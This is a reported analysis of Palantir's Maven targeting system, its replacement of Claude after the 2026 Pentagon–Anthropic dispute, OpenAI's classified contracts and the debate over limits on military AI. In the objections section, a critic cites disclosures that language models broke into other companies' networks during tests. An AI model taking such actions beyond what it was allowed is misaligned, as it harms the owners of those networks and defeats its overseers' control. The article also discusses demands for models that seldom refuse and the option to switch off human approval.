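The best-known military system built on Palantir's platform is the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to find targets and plan strikes. It came out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the military. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

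*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how people use Maven. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in drone and satellite video, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. AIP adds language models, which answer questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number later reached roughly 80,000, but that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

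Claude supplied Maven's language-model features from the start, according to CSIS. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further and said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". DISA had authorized Azure OpenAI Service for Secret data in February 2025, so the department was permitted to use other models, and Michael was probably referring to Maven and similar operational systems. His remark is still some of the best public evidence that the combination announced in August 2024 had not been widely adopted. Eighteen months after the announcement, Palantir's most prominent military system was running on Claude rather than an OpenAI model.

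Press accounts also tend to overlook OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified Azure clouds. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the second company, after Anthropic, to get approval for classified settings. It may have left out OpenAI because Microsoft held the approvals for those clouds.

### Replacing Claude

In early 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract from the previous July. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Anthropic refused.

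On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from anything they supplied for Pentagon work. Palantir therefore had to take it out of Maven.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had applied it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin halted the measures in March and blocked them permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on Anthropic in military contracts on 25 September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting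 of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). The Washington ruling matters more for Palantir's military work than the California one.

Palantir advertises AIP as software that works with many models, but replacing Claude in Maven was slow. The military kept using Claude during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start the transition, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. Two people familiar with Maven told the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Developers would have had to retest these with a new model and perhaps rewrite them. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The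 Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The exact date Maven stopped using Claude is unclear. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean summary of the story by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The summary lists Maven among those systems but gives no separate date for it, so only Michael's statement supports "months ago".

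On 11 October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. He said the department now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that application developers choose which model to use. Sankar had a commercial reason to make the switch sound easy, since Palantir sells the ability to change models.

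Michael had also said in September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Together, these statements are good evidence that OpenAI's models now run in Maven, or at least that its users have tried them there. But neither Michael nor Sankar is reported to have named the cloud that hosts the models, and no public source shows that Maven gets them through Azure. By then OpenAI also had its own classified contract.

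### OpenAI's own contract

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". On 27 February 2026, the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its agreement to classified networks. OpenAI could now deal with classified users directly instead of leaving them to Microsoft. The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in the combatant commands that run operations, and to help them install and use OpenAI's models.

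These details come from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The outlet sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Outsiders cannot check how the contract words these limits. The government blacked out all the text in its "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' classified agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may include one.

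One of the released documents, labelled P00003, caused a separate dispute. It listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse some requests for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a separate document shows OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February.

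Both parties deny that the phrase is in their contract. Evans said the department proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But the government's lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said the document was not final and promised the correct one.

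By OpenAI's own account, the department asked for models that seldom refuse, but there is no proof that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The February amendment has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under it, so the public cannot tell what replaced the disputed phrase. The document also does not show how OpenAI's models behave in Azure's classified clouds, where Microsoft sells them under its own terms.

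### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The companies were Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The announcement covered networks at IL6 and "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

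Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was "now approved" for these networks. The announcement itself was about agreements, and a company with an agreement may still need a security authorization for its product. A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the department gave no date by which any model would be available.

Microsoft and OpenAI are listed separately. Michael described Microsoft as one of the "infrastructure companies", so OpenAI might still run its models on Azure even when it sells them directly to the Pentagon. If it does, a Maven user could use an OpenAI model on Azure independently of the arrangement Palantir and Microsoft announced in 2024.

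### Objections and replies

The critics quoted here were responding to the contracts of 2025 and 2026, but their arguments also apply to the August 2024 agreement where it would involve using the same models for similar work.

Language models make mistakes, and in a targeting system a mistake can kill the wrong people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the companies are fit to help build the safeguards. Khlaaf pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, warned in a report carried by the Altoona Mirror (2026) that soldiers could rely too much on the technology.

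Sankar replies that people run the targeting process and that AI does not pick the targets. On CBS, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That leaves about 14 seconds for each strike. Other staff may examine the targets before or after planning, but the planner could hardly check any of them carefully. AIP also lets customers switch off human approval for some actions, so the amount of checking depends on how each command sets up its system.

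CSIS is more optimistic and thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It cites army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The result does not show how often such a small team would notice a model's mistake. The exercises also took place before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks.

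A second dispute is over who sets the limits on use. The August 2024 arrangement involves OpenAI's usage policies, Microsoft's terms of sale, Palantir's permission controls and the agency's own rules. The companies have not publicly explained how these fit together. OpenAI says its limits are in its contract with the Defense Department, but nothing public shows that they also bind an agency that gets the same model through Azure.

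The department holds that the law sets the limits and that suppliers must allow use for "all lawful purposes". Michael told CBS News in February that federal law and Pentagon policies already bar the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He added that "at some level" people have to trust the military.

Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July. Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that the department buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked Hegseth what counts as appropriate and whether the department plans to change the directive. Warren has the better argument on weapons, because the department can rewrite its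 own directive and what it then permits may still be lawful.

Leaving the limits to the companies also worries Khlaaf, because private corporations then help to decide matters in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including which safeguards a model has. Khlaaf agrees with the Pentagon that suppliers should not be in charge, but wants independent experts to assess the risks, whereas Michael asks the public to trust the military. Some suppliers have negotiated limits anyway. The Commercial Dispatch quotes a person familiar with the terms as saying that one unnamed company in the May agreements obtained language calling for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

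Limits on military use do little if nobody outside the military can check whether it follows them. Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details of the May contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The department's announcement offered only usage figures as evidence of success, such as more than 1.3 million staff having generated tens of millions of prompts. Warren asked for the full contracts and for the department's methods of comparing models and checking the targeting information they produce.

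Even the developers may not know how their models are used. Hundreds of Google employees made this point in a letter asking their chief executive to refuse classified work, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed about 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, doubts that the Pentagon always gets enough data from its suppliers to monitor how well their systems perform.

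OpenAI replies that it will work closely with the department to make sure the military uses its tools safely. Its engineers could see more than outsiders do if they work beside the users, and investigators with the right clearance could read AIP's logs. These are real checks, but the people carrying them out would work for the supplier or the government. Khlaaf says companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

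The Pentagon largely accepts the last objection, that agencies may come to depend on one supplier. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and presented the eight agreements as the solution. If one company falls behind or refuses to allow a particular use, the department can now turn to another. Sankar says Maven's users can already choose between models.

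Having more suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one model, but it also weakens the bargaining position of a developer that wants to restrict how the military uses its products. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to give up its conditions. The new contracts do not reduce the department's dependence on Palantir. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system for the 2027 financial year. Replacing the model inside Maven took months, and replacing Palantir would also mean rebuilding the data connections, the permissions and the procedures that tens of thousands of users have learned.
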